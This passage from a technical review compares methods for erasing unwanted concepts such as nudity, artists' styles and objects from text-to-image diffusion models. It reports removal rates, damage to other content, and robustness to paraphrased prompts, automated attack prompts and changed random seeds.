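| Method | Target still recognised | Loss on other objects, in points | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 7.2% | 19.5 | 11.2 minutes |
| AGE | 9.6% | 5.6 | 91.4 minutes |
| UCE | 7.8% | 6.7 | 7.2 seconds |
| Double projections | 0.8% | 2.4 | 7.4 seconds |

The new method did best on both measures, but UCE's average depends heavily on one object. After UCE erasure, golf balls were still recognisable in 56% of pictures in this test, compared with 0.8% in the original UCE paper. The two tests group similar objects differently and may use different anchors and lists of preserved words, so it is clearer that the new method beats UCE than by how much.

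The remaining loss of 2.4 points is possible because the method's guarantee of exact preservation covers only the listed embeddings. The text encoder also adds information about each word's position and mixes neighbouring words together, so the embedding that reaches cross-attention never quite matches the listed one.

### Newer generators

Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem in the flow-matching model FLUX by editing the embedding layers of the text encoders, where a word's representation doesn't yet depend on its position or neighbouring words. The targets remained recognisable in 1.0% of pictures, compared with 23.9% for UCE, and the loss on other objects was 0.6 points, compared with 2.2 for UCE. Closed-form methods are comparatively easy to move to new designs because an edit to a linear layer doesn't depend on how the rest of the model turns noise into pictures.

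ESD has fared worse. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) describes it as fundamentally incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3 and attributes this to the model's noise schedule. Zhang and colleagues left ESD out of their FLUX experiments because it works on predicted noise, which flow-matching models don't produce. These problems affect the original procedure more than the idea behind it. Guidance in a flow-matching model also uses the difference between predictions with and without the prompt, so a developer could reverse that difference in the same way.

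Redirection needs a larger adjustment for autoregressive generators, which build a picture from a sequence of image tokens and have no noise prediction to redirect. EAR (Erasure Autoregressive Model), a 2025 method, fine-tunes one such generator, Janus-Pro. A single token covers only a small patch of the picture and carries little information about the concept, so EAR accumulates gradients over a window of tokens before it updates the weights. It also uses a threshold to mask part of the loss, to reduce disturbance to unrelated parts of the picture.

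## Suppressing the concept's internal features

People can ask for nudity with a euphemism, a painter's name or a string of nonsense that happens to work, and an innocent prompt can produce it by accident. If the network represents nudity the same way in all these cases, through particular neurons or directions in its activations (the numbers that one layer passes to the next), developers could block that representation without anticipating the wording. They could also inspect the representation before removing it, which gradient ascent and prompt redirection don't allow.

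The argument holds only if the concept can be identified inside the network and separated from everything else that uses the same neurons. The second condition has proved harder to meet.

### Sparse autoencoders

Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, and a concept usually involves many of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network that rewrites a layer's activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature will match one recognisable thing.

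Let x be the vector of activations at one location in the half-finished picture. The SAE has an encoder, which computes the feature strengths z, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activations from them:

z = TopK(W_enc · (x − b))

x̂ = W_dec · z + b

The matrices W_enc and W_dec and the offset b are learned. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one feature adds to the activations. Training uses no feature labels and minimises the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a term that discourages features from going permanently unused. Because the SAE can use only k features for each x, it reconstructs x best when each feature captures a pattern that recurs as a unit.

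For example, suppose activations have two coordinates and b is zero. The feature "grass" has direction (1, 0), and the feature "horse" has direction (0.6, 0.8). Where a horse stands on grass, both features have strength 1, so the activation is (1.6, 0.8). Setting "horse" to zero leaves (1, 0), the activation for grass alone.

Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, find the features for a concept by comparing pictures that show it with pictures that don't. With μ_c(i) for the average strength of feature i in the first set and μ_o(i) for its average in the second, the score is

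score(i) = μ_c(i) / Σⱼ μ_c(j) − μ_o(i) / Σⱼ μ_o(j)

A feature that makes up 6% of all feature activity in horse pictures and 1% in other pictures scores 0.05. A grass feature equally common in both sets scores zero. Most features score close to zero for any concept.

### SAeUron

SAeUron leaves the image generator's weights alone and inserts a trained SAE between two of its blocks. At every denoising step, it does the following:

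1. Encode the activations at each location.
2. Find the concept's features that are stronger than their average over a set of validation pictures, and multiply each by γ · μ_c(i), where γ is a negative number.
3. Decode the result, add back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct, and pass it to the next block.

The negative multiplier goes further than switching the feature off, since it pushes the activations away from the concept.

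Cywiński and Deja trained one sparse autoencoder for styles and another for objects, on activations from 81,600 prompts. To check whether the features reflect the image rather than the prompt, they used activations from the unprompted pass of classifier-free guidance. A simple classifier using only about two selected features per object could identify the object in most denoising steps. But randomly chosen features also did much better than guessing, so features other than the few that SAeUron blocks also carry information about the object.

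The SAeUron paper tested removal on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of 50 styles and 20 kinds of object, using a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned for it. When SAeUron removed a style, a classifier failed to find that style in 96.8% of pictures, and still recognised other styles in 98.7% and objects in 98.1%. This was the best overall result of the ten methods compared. Objects were harder to remove: the classifier failed to find the target in 84.2% of pictures, and recognised other objects in 90.1% and styles in only 76.8%. The average of these three figures, 83.7%, was well above ESD's 64.1% and UCE's 56.1%, but below the 94.3% of SalUn, a method that retrains selected weights.

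### Distorted activations

A multiplier of −1 was enough for styles, but objects needed multipliers as low as −30. In the two-coordinate example, a multiplier of −5 turns (1.6, 0.8) into (−2, −4), which is 2.5 times as long and points in roughly the opposite direction. The later layers received no such activations during training.

*Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in SAeUron itself. At SAeUron's median multiplier, about half of the altered activations had lengths outside the normal range. A vision-language model found artefacts, such as grey blobs and ghostly outlines, in 57% of SAeUron's pictures and 2% of the original model's. SAeUron's true rate may be higher, because the same vision-language model missed many artefacts from SAEmnesia, a related method whose SAE learns from labelled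 concepts. It flagged 39.5% of a SAEmnesia sample in which most human raters saw artefacts in 90.7%. UnlearnCanvas counts the removal of a horse as successful even if a grey blob appears in its place.

Cassano and colleagues used the SAE to detect the concept but no longer to steer the generator. Wherever the concept's features are active, their method overwrites the activations with those from a randomly chosen location in the same picture where the features are inactive, so every value comes from the generator itself. Applied to SAeUron, this cut the artefact rate from 57% to 16.3%, while removal fell only slightly, from 87.2% to 85.4%. The method also has to replace activations at neighbouring locations. Without this, removal fell to 49.1%, which suggests that traces of an object spread beyond the places where its features are active. For dogs, the artefact rate fell only from 56.9% to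 52.9%.

Attack results from Cassano and colleagues show that blocking a few features doesn't make the prompt's wording irrelevant, which matters for the central argument for suppressing features. Cywiński and Deja had reported that SAeUron lost little accuracy when an automated search added five tokens to the prompt to bring the concept back. Cassano and colleagues used the same attack settings on objects, and SAeUron's removal rate fell from 83.7% to 34.2%. Replacing activations didn't solve this, as the rate still fell from 84.6% to 28.3%.

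### Writing the correction into the weights

SAeUron increases the time needed to generate each picture. Cywiński and Deja put the increase at 10%, but Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Acupuncturist*, measured 73.3% on SDXL-Turbo, a distilled model that needs only one to four denoising steps. On the same model, SAFREE, which edits the prompt's embeddings, added 14.4%, and TraSCE, which steers the denoising path, added 125.8%. Xiahou and colleagues estimate that, at $4 an hour for a processor, the three methods would add $110 to $960 per million pictures.

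They also object that anyone who downloads a model with such a module can delete the module and recover the original generator. This objection is decisive for openly released weights, but it matters little to a company that runs the model on its own servers and accepts only prompts. Such a company can even benefit from a separate module, because it can adjust or withdraw the module without retraining.

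Concept Acupuncturist therefore uses SAEs only during training:

1. Run prompts with and without the concept, and score the features of four publicly available SAEs, each of which covers a different cross-attention block.
2. Choose the block that contains the highest-scoring feature, and keep every feature there that scores at least 20% as much.
3. Multiply the top feature by a negative factor, between −5 and −9 depending on the concept, and the others by proportionally smaller factors.
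4. Decode the result. These SAEs encode the change that a block makes to its input, so adding the decoded change to the input gives a corrected output, y′.
5. Train that one block to produce the corrected output by itself.

With f for the block, x for its recorded inputs and y for its original outputs, the loss is

L = average of ‖f(x) − y′‖² on concept prompts + λ · average of ‖f(x) − y‖² on other prompts

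Training needs only the recorded inputs and outputs, so it doesn't have to generate pictures. This cut training time from 1,250 to 670 seconds. The developer then discards the SAEs, and the finished model runs at its original speed.

Xiahou and colleagues tested the method on four concepts. The table gives the share of images in which a classifier did not detect the target concept. SDXL-Turbo generated the images in a single denoising step.

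| Target | Unedited model | SAeUron | Concept Acupuncturist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 7.4% | 13.8% | 94.2% |
| Van Gogh's style | 57.7% | 76.9% | 95.9% |
| Church | 1.6% | 50.0% | 84.4% |
| Parachute | 1.6% | 34.0% | 45.6% |
| Average | 17.8% | 43.7% | 80.0% |

The average gain over SAeUron, the best competing method, is 36.34 percentage points. With four denoising steps, the gain over the best competitor is 24.10 points.

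Much of Concept Acupuncturist's lead comes from the choice of model. Most of the competing methods were built for generators with dozens of steps, and ESD changed almost nothing in the one-step test. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, Concept Acupuncturist's advantage is in retention. SAeUron removed slightly more there, 97.4% against 95.4%, but it changed unrelated pictures much more, with an FID against the original model's outputs of 267 compared with 82.

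Training a block to imitate strongly altered activations can also reproduce their side effects. Prompts for nudity sometimes produced images with no person, and removing Van Gogh's style could damage the main subject, so Xiahou and colleagues recommend a weaker factor in that case. Removing parachutes often left scraps of fabric in the image. They suggest that the SAEs split "parachute" over more features than "nudity". Concepts in the same block can also interfere with each other. When both churches and parachutes were removed, the success rate for churches fell from 80% to 64%.

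### Neurons that serve several concepts

Some methods look for the relevant weights directly, without an SAE. In *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026) tried switching such weights off in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They use "concept neuron" to mean a single weight in the cross-attention matrices. Switching off the 23 concept neurons they had identified for Van Gogh removed his style but also damaged unrelated pictures, such as a realistic portrait of a man. Switching off the 14 for "dog" didn't stop the model from drawing dogs. Evidently, the Van Gogh weights also served other concepts, and much of what the model uses to draw dogs lay outside the 14.

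Their own method, TRuST, retrains the selected weights instead of deleting them, and repeats the selection after every update. To make the selection, it generates a picture from the concept's prompt and computes the gradient of the picture's CLIP score for each cross-attention weight. It selects a weight if the size of its gradient exceeds the mean by more than two standard deviations. It then updates only the selected weights, using one of two losses:

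L = β · (number of selected weights) + L_keep

L = β · log |∂ε̂/∂θ| + L_keep

The first loss is meant to leave fewer weights with a strong influence on the concept. The second makes the predicted noise less sensitive to the weights when the prompt names the concept. L_keep is the ordinary training error on pictures to be preserved. As printed, the first loss is a count, which changes only in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide training. The code presumably uses a smooth substitute.

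The first loss cut the share of I2P prompts that produced nudity from 17.9% to 0.11%. Under UnlearnDiffAtk, an attack that uses the model's weights to search for prompts, the share fell from 79.7% to 1.2%. FID changed by 0.016, and the CLIP score fell from 31.3 to 30.95. The second loss removed slightly less nudity but took only 60 training steps and 15 minutes.

It is less clear how much the repeated selection contributes. SalUn selects its weights once, from gradients of the noise error. When Mansi and colleagues made SalUn repeat its selection at every step, it needed 900 steps instead of 1,300, but training time rose from two hours to six. TRuST also differs from SalUn in its selection signal and losses, which probably account for much of its lead.

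TRuST can also remove a combination of concepts while preserving the individual concepts. Mansi and colleagues removed "boy holding a gun" but kept boys and guns. Removing four such combinations lowered the CLIP score for those prompts from 31.3 to 21.1 and changed FID on other prompts by 0.75. A method that blocks the features for "gun" wherever they occur couldn't remove the combination and still keep guns.

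### Bounding the change to everything else

*BARRIER* (Miksa, Krukowski and colleagues, 2026) starts with what the model should retain. It aims to limit the change in a layer's output over whole regions of possible activations, whereas UCE preserves the output for a list of chosen words.

The method records a layer's activations on the forget set and finds the main directions in which they vary. Along each direction, it marks the range that these activations cover, leaving out the most extreme 5% at each end. It does not restrict edits inside this range, but it protects the neighbouring ranges on both sides, out to roughly where the other activations end.

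If training changes the layer's weight matrix by ΔW, the layer's output changes by ΔW · z, where z is the activation measured from the forget set's average. Interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers, gives the smallest and largest change anywhere in a protected region. BARRIER adds the squares of both values to the training loss. It also penalises changes that affect all activations equally and changes in directions unrelated to the forget set.

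If the forget range along a single direction runs from −1 to 1 and the protected range from 1 to 3, raising the weight by 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.1 in the forget range but by up to 0.3 in the protected range. A linear layer can't change its output substantially in the forget range while leaving the protected range unchanged. The penalty therefore also restrains forgetting, as Miksa and colleagues acknowledge, and the developer has to choose how heavily to weight it.

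The forgetting itself comes from redirection, in which training makes the prediction for "a photo of a nude person" match the one for a clothed person. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, detections of exposed body parts on I2P fell from 743 to 17, while FID rose from 14.10 to 16.61. In the same comparison, GLoCE, a 2025 method, did better on both measures, with 8 detections and an FID of 13.39.

On FLUX.1 [dev], BARRIER reduced detections from 605 to 171, the lowest total of the methods compared. FID rose from 21.32 to 31.11, although the CLIP score barely changed. EraseAnything, an earlier method designed for this type of model, left 199 detections with an FID of 21.75, so BARRIER removed slightly more but changed the look of ordinary pictures much more. BARRIER's mathematical guarantee doesn't rule out such a change, because it limits changes in the protected layer's response, not in the finished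 picture. Miksa and colleagues also state that the guarantee doesn't ensure that the concept is gone.

### A learned mask for FLUX

Mansi and colleagues switched off weights they had identified one by one. In *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) instead used training to select which neurons to delete, while penalising damage to other content. They worked on FLUX.1 [schnell], a distilled version of FLUX.

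Write F(x_T, c) for the final output that the edited model produces from noise x_T and prompt c, and F_ref for the original model's output. The loss is

L = average of ‖F(x_T, c) − F_ref(x_T, ∅)‖² + β · average of ‖F(x_T, n) − F_ref(x_T, n)‖²

where c is a prompt for the unwanted concept and n a harmless one. The first term moves the output for the concept towards that for the empty prompt, and the second preserves harmless content. ESD and Concept Ablation correct the prediction at individual denoising steps, but this loss looks only at the end result and leaves the model free to reach it by any path.

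Training has to trace the effect of each neuron back through every generation step. To save memory, it stores only the intermediate pictures and recomputes the rest when needed. The mask starts with continuous values, which become zeros and ones at the end. Twenty prompts were enough when they were selected to give pictures with consistent backgrounds. Nudity then remained in 4% of test pictures, compared with 28% without that selection.

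| Target | Detected before | Detected after |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity, ordinary prompts | 64% | 4% |
| Nudity, I2P prompts | 30% | 9% |
| Film and comic characters | 100% | 10% |
| Guns, knives and drugs | 100% | 43% |
| Painting styles | 37% | 1% |

FID for the nudity model rose only from 40.4 to 41.3. The result for styles is less impressive than it looks, because the original FLUX rarely produced those styles convincingly. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak result for guns, knives and drugs to the small size of these objects in the picture. The competing methods still left the objects detectable in 78% to 90% of pictures.

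Masking neurons only in the feed-forward layers, which process each location separately, left nudity in 58% of pictures. Masking them only in the normalisation layers, which rescale activations, left it in 28%, and masking them in both left it in 4%. In FLUX, at least, deleting neurons can remove a concept with little damage elsewhere, but those neurons are spread across different kinds of layer.

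### Redirecting the prompt's embeddings

A developer can also intervene before the text reaches the image network. SAFREE removes the part of a token's embedding that points in an unsafe direction. For a single unsafe direction u of length 1, the basic operation on an embedding e is

e′ = e − (e · u) · u

SAFREE gives the same result as UCE in the two-dimensional example from the section on redirection, but it changes the embeddings of each prompt, whereas UCE changes the weights once. SafeRedir (2026) also works at generation time, redirecting the embeddings of unsafe prompts without altering the generator.

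In the comparison by Mansi and colleagues, SAFREE cut the share of I2P prompts that produced nudity from 17.9% to 3.4%. FID changed by 0.70, and the CLIP score was almost the same as the original model's. The share was 28.2% for prompts found by UnlearnDiffAtk. Overall, these results are good for a method that needs no training and adds only 14.4% to the running time. But SAFREE and SafeRedir act on the text, so they depend on the unsafe meaning being detectable in the embeddings. They lose the main advantage of working on features inside the image network, and users who have the weights can remove them as easily as they can remove SAeUron.

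### Guidance on top of an unlearned model

An unlearned model can also be protected at generation time, for instance by using "nudity" as a negative prompt. In experiments reported in November 2025, adding prompt-based guidance to an already unlearned model brought little benefit and sometimes made protection worse.

The guidance formula suggests why. A negative prompt replaces the empty prompt in the formula, so it steers the image away from whatever the model predicts for the unwanted concept. In the earlier numerical example, the original model predicted 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 for "Van Gogh". With guidance strength w, using his name as the negative prompt moves the result away from his style by changing it by −0.3w. After ESD, the prediction for "Van Gogh" is −0.1, and the same negative prompt changes the result by +0.3w. If a disguised request still produces his style after unlearning,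 the negative prompt now strengthens that style. If the developer has instead redirected "Van Gogh" to the empty prompt, both predictions are 0.2 and the negative prompt has no effect.

A negative prompt would work again if it still evoked the concept in the unlearned model. To find one, the developer would have to search for the same kind of prompt an attacker wants.

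## Does the removal hold for unsafe prompts not used in training?

Nobody can list every prompt that asks for nudity, so an unlearned model will always receive some that weren't used in its training. Park and colleagues argue that erasing a word still leaves its synonyms and indirect expressions able to produce nudity, whereas training on images changes what the model draws, whatever the wording. Defenders of concept-level methods expect image-based training to fail on some of these prompts, because a few hundred images can't show every form a category takes.

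The two sides often rely on different tests. Write f(p) for the share of starting noises with which a model draws the unwanted content for the prompt p. Researchers then measure four different things:

- With ordinary new prompts, they estimate the average of f over requests that people might plausibly write.
- With paraphrases and associated words, they estimate the average over requests that avoid the wording used in unlearning.
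- With automated search, they look for the highest f that a program can find within a given budget.
- With new starting noise, they estimate f for a single prompt, which one picture can't reveal.

A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. If f averages 1% over ordinary prompts, there may still be a prompt for which it is 100%.

### Ordinary new prompts

The most direct comparison of the two families comes from the AlignGuard experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Liu and colleagues used 8,000 test prompts from their own CoProV2 dataset, the 4,703 prompts of I2P and 932 from Unsafe Diffusion. They checked the images with two detectors, NudeNet and Q16 (a classifier for inappropriate images), and the table shows the share flagged. SLD (Safe Latent Diffusion) steers the model away from unsafe content during generation without changing its weights.

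| Method | CoProV2 | I2P | Unsafe Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| UCE | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| SLD | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| ESD-u | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| AlignGuard | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

The CoProV2 test prompts are new to the model but fairly similar to the training prompts, since the same language model wrote both from the same 723 concepts. People wrote the other two sets. AlignGuard cut the share of flagged images by 86% on CoProV2 and by 69% on each of the human-written sets, so some of its success on CoProV2 is probably due to the similarity between the test and training prompts. It still had the lowest share of flagged images on all three sets.

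This is good evidence that preference training carries over to new prompts, but weaker evidence that images work better than words for specifying what to remove, because the prompt-based methods used only seven category names.

A second result bears on the objection that a finite set of images can't cover a category. Liu and colleagues tested each of their seven adapters on every category before merging them. The adapter trained on hate cut the flagged share for sexual prompts from 0.54 to 0.11, while the adapter trained on sexual content cut it to 0.16. They suggest that the categories share visual features and that some prompts about hate contain sexual slurs. Training on one set of pictures evidently affected others well outside it. Another possible explanation is that all the adapters make pictures tamer in general. Testing an adapter trained on pairs with no unsafe content would help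 to tell the two explanations apart.

Park and colleagues tested DUO mainly on prompts designed to defeat safeguards and reported no rate for ordinary unsafe prompts. DUO did well on new prompts in the CePU experiments, which partly makes up for the missing result, but the other methods in that comparison also used preferences.

Concept-level methods vary widely on ordinary prompts. Pham and colleagues removed nudity and counted exposed body parts on I2P. Of the original 743 detections, 355 remained with AP, a redirection method that also searches for concepts worth protecting, 300 with AGE and 253 with UCE. Training with varied contexts cut these counts to 172, 244 and 196, respectively. The best concept-level methods, such as ACE and GLoCE, did at least as well as the critic-guided method, which trains on a detector's reward. These studies used different settings, but nothing in their results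 suggests that training on images is necessary for good results on ordinary prompts.

Rates on these benchmarks also need to be compared with the unedited model's rate. On I2P, the detectors used for AlignGuard flagged only 36% of the unedited model's pictures. A model that had unlearned nothing would therefore have a defence success rate of 64%.

### Paraphrases and associated words

Many erasure methods train on a concept's name alone and are then tested on similar prompts. To measure the effect of more detailed prompts, Pham and colleagues removed five objects at once from Stable Diffusion and tested the model with 2,500 prompts at five levels of complexity. The simplest prompts had the form "Image of Cassette Player". The next level placed the object in a scene, such as a stage floor during band practice, and the last three specified close-up, mid-range and long-range views. An object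 counted as removed if it was missing from an image classifier's top five predictions.

| Method | Name only | In a scene | Close-up | Mid-range | Long-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 93.4% | 64.4% | 77.4% | 69.8% | 72.2% |
| ESD, diversified | 69.2% | 86.4% | 85.4% | 81.0% | 88.6% |
| AP | 96.6% | 76.2% | 87.8% | 75.4% | 78.6% |
| AP, diversified | 69.6% | 89.2% | 88.0% | 81.4% | 89.8% |
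| AGE | 81.4% | 57.2% | 68.2% | 55.6% | 60.2% |
| AGE, diversified | 96.2% | 94.6% | 98.4% | 92.8% | 95.0% |
| UCE | 86.4% | 86.0% | 87.8% | 90.0% | 93.4% |
| UCE, diversified | 87.6% | 90.8% | 90.0% | 91.8% | 92.2% |

ESD's removal rate fell by 29 percentage points when the prompt placed the object in a scene, even though the prompt still named it. This supports the criticism that keyword-based erasure can depend on the training prompt. It also shows why tests that use only the object's name overstate how well a method works. In *Unlearning at the Starting Line*, which used such prompts, a classifier recognised the erased object in only 0.24% of pictures after ESD. That experiment removed one object at a time and counted only the classifier's top prediction, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the simpler prompts probably account for some of the difference.

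UCE is also prompt-based, but it did no worse in complex prompts than in simple ones. This is probably because UCE changes how the cross-attention layers translate the name itself, so the change applies wherever the name appears, while ESD trains the network's response to a whole prompt.

Training on varied prompts helped ESD and AP on all four kinds of complex prompt, but made both much worse on the bare name. Because the scene prompts follow the same pattern as the varied training prompts, the two methods' gains of 0.2 to 16.4 points on close-up, mid-range and long-range views are better evidence of generalisation.

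Every prompt in that test contains the object's name. To test recovery without a name, Pham and colleagues erased Mario from a model, then prompted it with descriptions of his appearance and surroundings, generating pictures with 200 seeds. The pictures resembled Mario less after diversified AP than after plain AP. This part of the comparison doesn't include ESD, UCE, AGE or ACE.

Wu and colleagues make the strongest claim about associated words. They report that using DoCo to remove "Van Gogh" also disables "Starry Night", and that removing "Dog" disables "Husky", but their evidence is a few example pictures. Their measurements use only prompts that name the concept, with 80 templates and ten pictures for each. On these prompts, CLIP classified 35.8% of pictures as Snoopy after DoCo, only slightly less than the 38.6% after ESD. The share was 40.3% after SPM, which trains a very small adapter.

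To test associated words properly, researchers would first have to decide which words should stop working. A husky is a dog, so a model that has unlearned dogs shouldn't draw one. *The Starry Night* is a painting in Van Gogh's style, but a starry night is also an ordinary subject for a picture. If the test required "starry night" to stop working, a method could pass by blocking all pictures of night skies, which would damage the model.

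None of these experiments includes a model trained on pairs of images. Park and colleagues give no separate rate for synonyms of "nudity" after DUO, so the evidence for their claim that wording matters less after training on images comes from prompts much stranger than synonyms.

### Prompts found by automated search

Researchers can test an unlearned model with attack prompts that existed before it did, or they can use its weights to search for new ones. Prompts found with the weights are a harder test, but that test only matters where an attacker can obtain the weights.

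Park and colleagues compared DUO with ESD, UCE and SPM on both kinds, using Stable Diffusion 1.4. For nudity, they used 95 ready-made prompts from the Ring-A-Bell attack and 200 from the SneakyPrompt attack, whose developers had tuned them on the original model. For violence, they used 250 from Ring-A-Bell. They also ran two attacks that use the model's weights.

DUO blocked most of the nudity attacks and outperformed the other three methods at a similar level of retention. Any method can block more attacks by damaging the model further, so Park and colleagues were right to plot defence against retention at five strengths of DUO. They present the competing methods' rates only as points on graphs.

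The nudity result is less certain because the same detector, NudeNet, selected DUO's training pairs and evaluated the finished model. If NudeNet misses some kind of nudity, the "safe" images in the training pairs may contain it, and the test won't reveal the problem. With 95 prompts, a true rate of 90% also has a sampling error of about ±6 percentage points, so small differences between methods mean little.

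Liu and colleagues ran four search-based attacks on AlignGuard and ESD-u. The detectors flagged roughly a tenth of AlignGuard's images, between a fifth and two fifths of ESD-u's, and between two fifths and two thirds of the unedited model's. The searches started from CoProV2 test prompts, so the attack prompts also derive from the same source as AlignGuard's training data.

Both studies favour training on images, but they compare it with concept-level methods from 2023. Later concept-level methods range from almost fully robust to much weaker under attack. TRuST let through only about 1% of prompts in an attack that used its weights, whereas SAeUron's removal rate for objects fell by more than half under attack. Diversified prompts reduced Ring-A-Bell's success rate against AP from about 50% to about 40%. Some concept-level methods are vulnerable to such prompts, but the evidence doesn't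 show that this vulnerability is inherent to the approach.

The number of queries an attack is allowed can matter as much as the choice of method. Mansi, Marzari and Leofante (2026), in *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, attacked versions of SD-Turbo from which ESD, UCE and TraSCE had removed sexual content. With 100 queries, no attack succeeded, so all three models would have looked perfectly safe. With 10,000, the attacks succeeded in fewer than a tenth of cases against ESD but in more than half against UCE and TraSCE. The success rates were still rising at that point and varied more between repeated runs than they did with fewer queries.

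### A statistical bound on leakage

Mansi and colleagues proposed replacing the search with a statistical guarantee. They take a large sample of the text embeddings in a neighbourhood around a concept, because testing every one is impossible. They then calculate an upper bound on the true probability that the unlearned model draws the concept when given an embedding from that neighbourhood.

Two classifiers supply the measurements. One checks whether a sampled embedding still expresses the concept, and the other checks whether the resulting picture shows it. The bound is

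p ≤ p̂_text + p̂_image + ê_text + ê_image + margin

Here p̂_text is the share of samples in which the embedding no longer expresses the concept. These samples test nothing, so the method counts them as possible leaks. The term p̂_image is the share of pictures that show the concept. The two ê terms are the classifiers' error rates, and the margin allows for chance.

The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which says how far an average of independent samples is likely to fall below the true average. To be wrong by more than m with a probability of at most δ, one needs

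n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2m²)

samples. With m = 0.015 and δ = 0.004, that is about 12,270 pictures. Embeddings are much cheaper to test than pictures, so Mansi and colleagues used about 138,000 of them and allowed a margin of only 0.005. Two margins of each size add up to 0.04, and the whole bound holds with 99% confidence.

They certified six methods on ten painting styles, three kinds of unsafe content (hate, sexual content and violence) and ten celebrities. Each cell gives the average bound for SD-Turbo, then for SDXL-Turbo.

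| Method | Styles | Unsafe content | Celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Ablation | 39.5% / 29.9% | 28.9% / 16.8% | 10.5% / 31.9% |
| ESD | 63.7% / 28.2% | 20.8% / 54.6% | 55.2% / 54.2% |
| MACE | 42.7% / 50.1% | 21.9% / 32.5% | 53.6% / 21.3% |
| SSD | 54.6% / 46.6% | 71.1% / 69.9% | 65.2% / 54.2% |
| UCE | 5.1% / 25.9% | 49.2% / 30.9% | 5.3% / 50.8% |
| CoGFD | 8.2% / 15.1% | 19.5% / 48.0% | 9.5% / 31.7% |

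SSD (Selective Synaptic Dampening) weakens the weights that matter most for what the model should forget, and CoGFD was developed to erase combinations of concepts. The study included no preference-trained model, so it can't settle the dispute between the two families. It does show how poorly a result transfers from one model to another, since UCE's bound for celebrities is almost the lowest possible on SD-Turbo and one of the highest on SDXL-Turbo.

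The bound was higher than every attack's success rate in 32 of 36 cases, by about 16 percentage points on average. Mansi and colleagues conclude that attacks can seriously underestimate the remaining risk. Their experiment with larger search budgets supports this directly, but the gap between the bound and the attack rates is weaker evidence, because an upper bound can be far above the true value. In their worked example, the bound for violence in the unedited SDXL-Turbo is 73.7%, but only 15.8 points of this come from pictures in which the classifier detected violence. Embeddings that had lost the concept contribute 26.8 points, classifier errors 27.1 and the margins 4.0.

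In the other four cases, three of which involved MACE, an attack's success rate exceeded the bound. Mansi and colleagues report that the successful prompts were barely coherent and probably lay outside the sampled neighbourhood. The bound also applies only to an average over that neighbourhood, so it doesn't rule out individual inputs that always produce the concept.

The guarantee also relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which requires independent samples, but the 138,000 embeddings for each concept are variations on only 600 prompts. Variations on one prompt probably behave alike, and if they do, the real uncertainty is larger than the stated margin. The bounds therefore don't prove that a concept is inaccessible, but they are useful for finding models that deserve a closer look, and they take less computing time (25 minutes) than the attacks that adapt to a model (40 and 114 minutes).

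### The same prompt with new starting noise

An unlearned model can also fail on the same prompt when the random seed changes. Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, took prompts that had produced no forbidden content with a benchmark's fixed seed and reran them with other seeds. The content returned in up to 55% of the pictures, depending on the unlearning method. They call this "probabilistic forgetting".

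Incomplete removal is enough to produce this effect. Suppose a model draws nudity in 20% of pictures for every prompt in a test. Then 80% of the prompts will seem safe when tested with one seed, but only about 1% will when tested with 20. Users can ask for another picture, so the chance of failure over several attempts is often more relevant than the chance of failure in one.

The 55% means either that the method fails on more than half of all pictures or that the fixed seed was unusually favourable. If all seeds are alike on average, prompts that passed with one seed should fail with the others no more often than prompts in general.

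*Unlearning at the Starting Line*, a follow-up from the same group, gives counts for five concept-level methods on SD-Turbo. The experiment used 200 prompts for explicit content from the Six-CD benchmark, first with one fixed seed and then with 20 seeds per prompt. OpenNSFW2, a detector of explicit images, classified the outputs.

| Method | Explicit, one seed (200 pictures) | Explicit, 20 seeds (4,000 pictures) |
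|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 56.0% | 51.3% |
| AP | 6.0% | 7.4% |
| AGE | 6.5% | 9.4% |
| ACE | 13.5% | 14.0% |
| ESD | 16.0% | 20.0% |
| Receler | 22.0% | 16.9% |

The average rates are fairly similar in the two columns, so a fixed seed doesn't necessarily hide most failures. But it can mislead anyone comparing methods, as ESD looks better than Receler with one seed and worse with 20. A six-point difference between two samples of 200 pictures could easily be chance. A single seed is even less informative about a particular prompt, since it gives only one picture to judge f(p) from.

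Komaei Koma and colleagues blame the way unlearning methods choose their training noise. Training can include only a limited number of updates, because each one risks damaging other content. If the noise is random, many updates use starting points from which the model would not have drawn the concept anyway. Their remedy generates a picture from each candidate noise, has a classifier estimate the probability that the picture shows the concept, and multiplies the forgetting loss by that probability divided by the batch average. For four candidates with probabilities of 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25 and the weights are 3.6, 0.4, 0 and 0. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, this reduced failures by an average of 61.4% across four methods.

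It did less well in the follow-up on SD-Turbo. Failures over 20 seeds fell from 800 to 412 for ESD and from 675 to 516 for Receler, but rose for AGE, AP and ACE. AGE and AP had a quarter of the usual number of training rounds in that test, which may explain their results, but ACE had the full number. The follow-up's own method searches for starting noise that brings the concept back, then trains against it. It reduced failures for all five methods, from 17.6% for AGE to 90.4% for Receler. If judged on the single fixed seed, the same training would have seemed to make AGE and AP slightly worse.

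Preference-trained models need the same test. Park and colleagues repeated their DUO experiments with four random seeds and found that the trade-off between defence and retention barely changed. This suggests that the average result is stable, but different prompts could still fail with each seed.

### Harmful combinations of safe concepts

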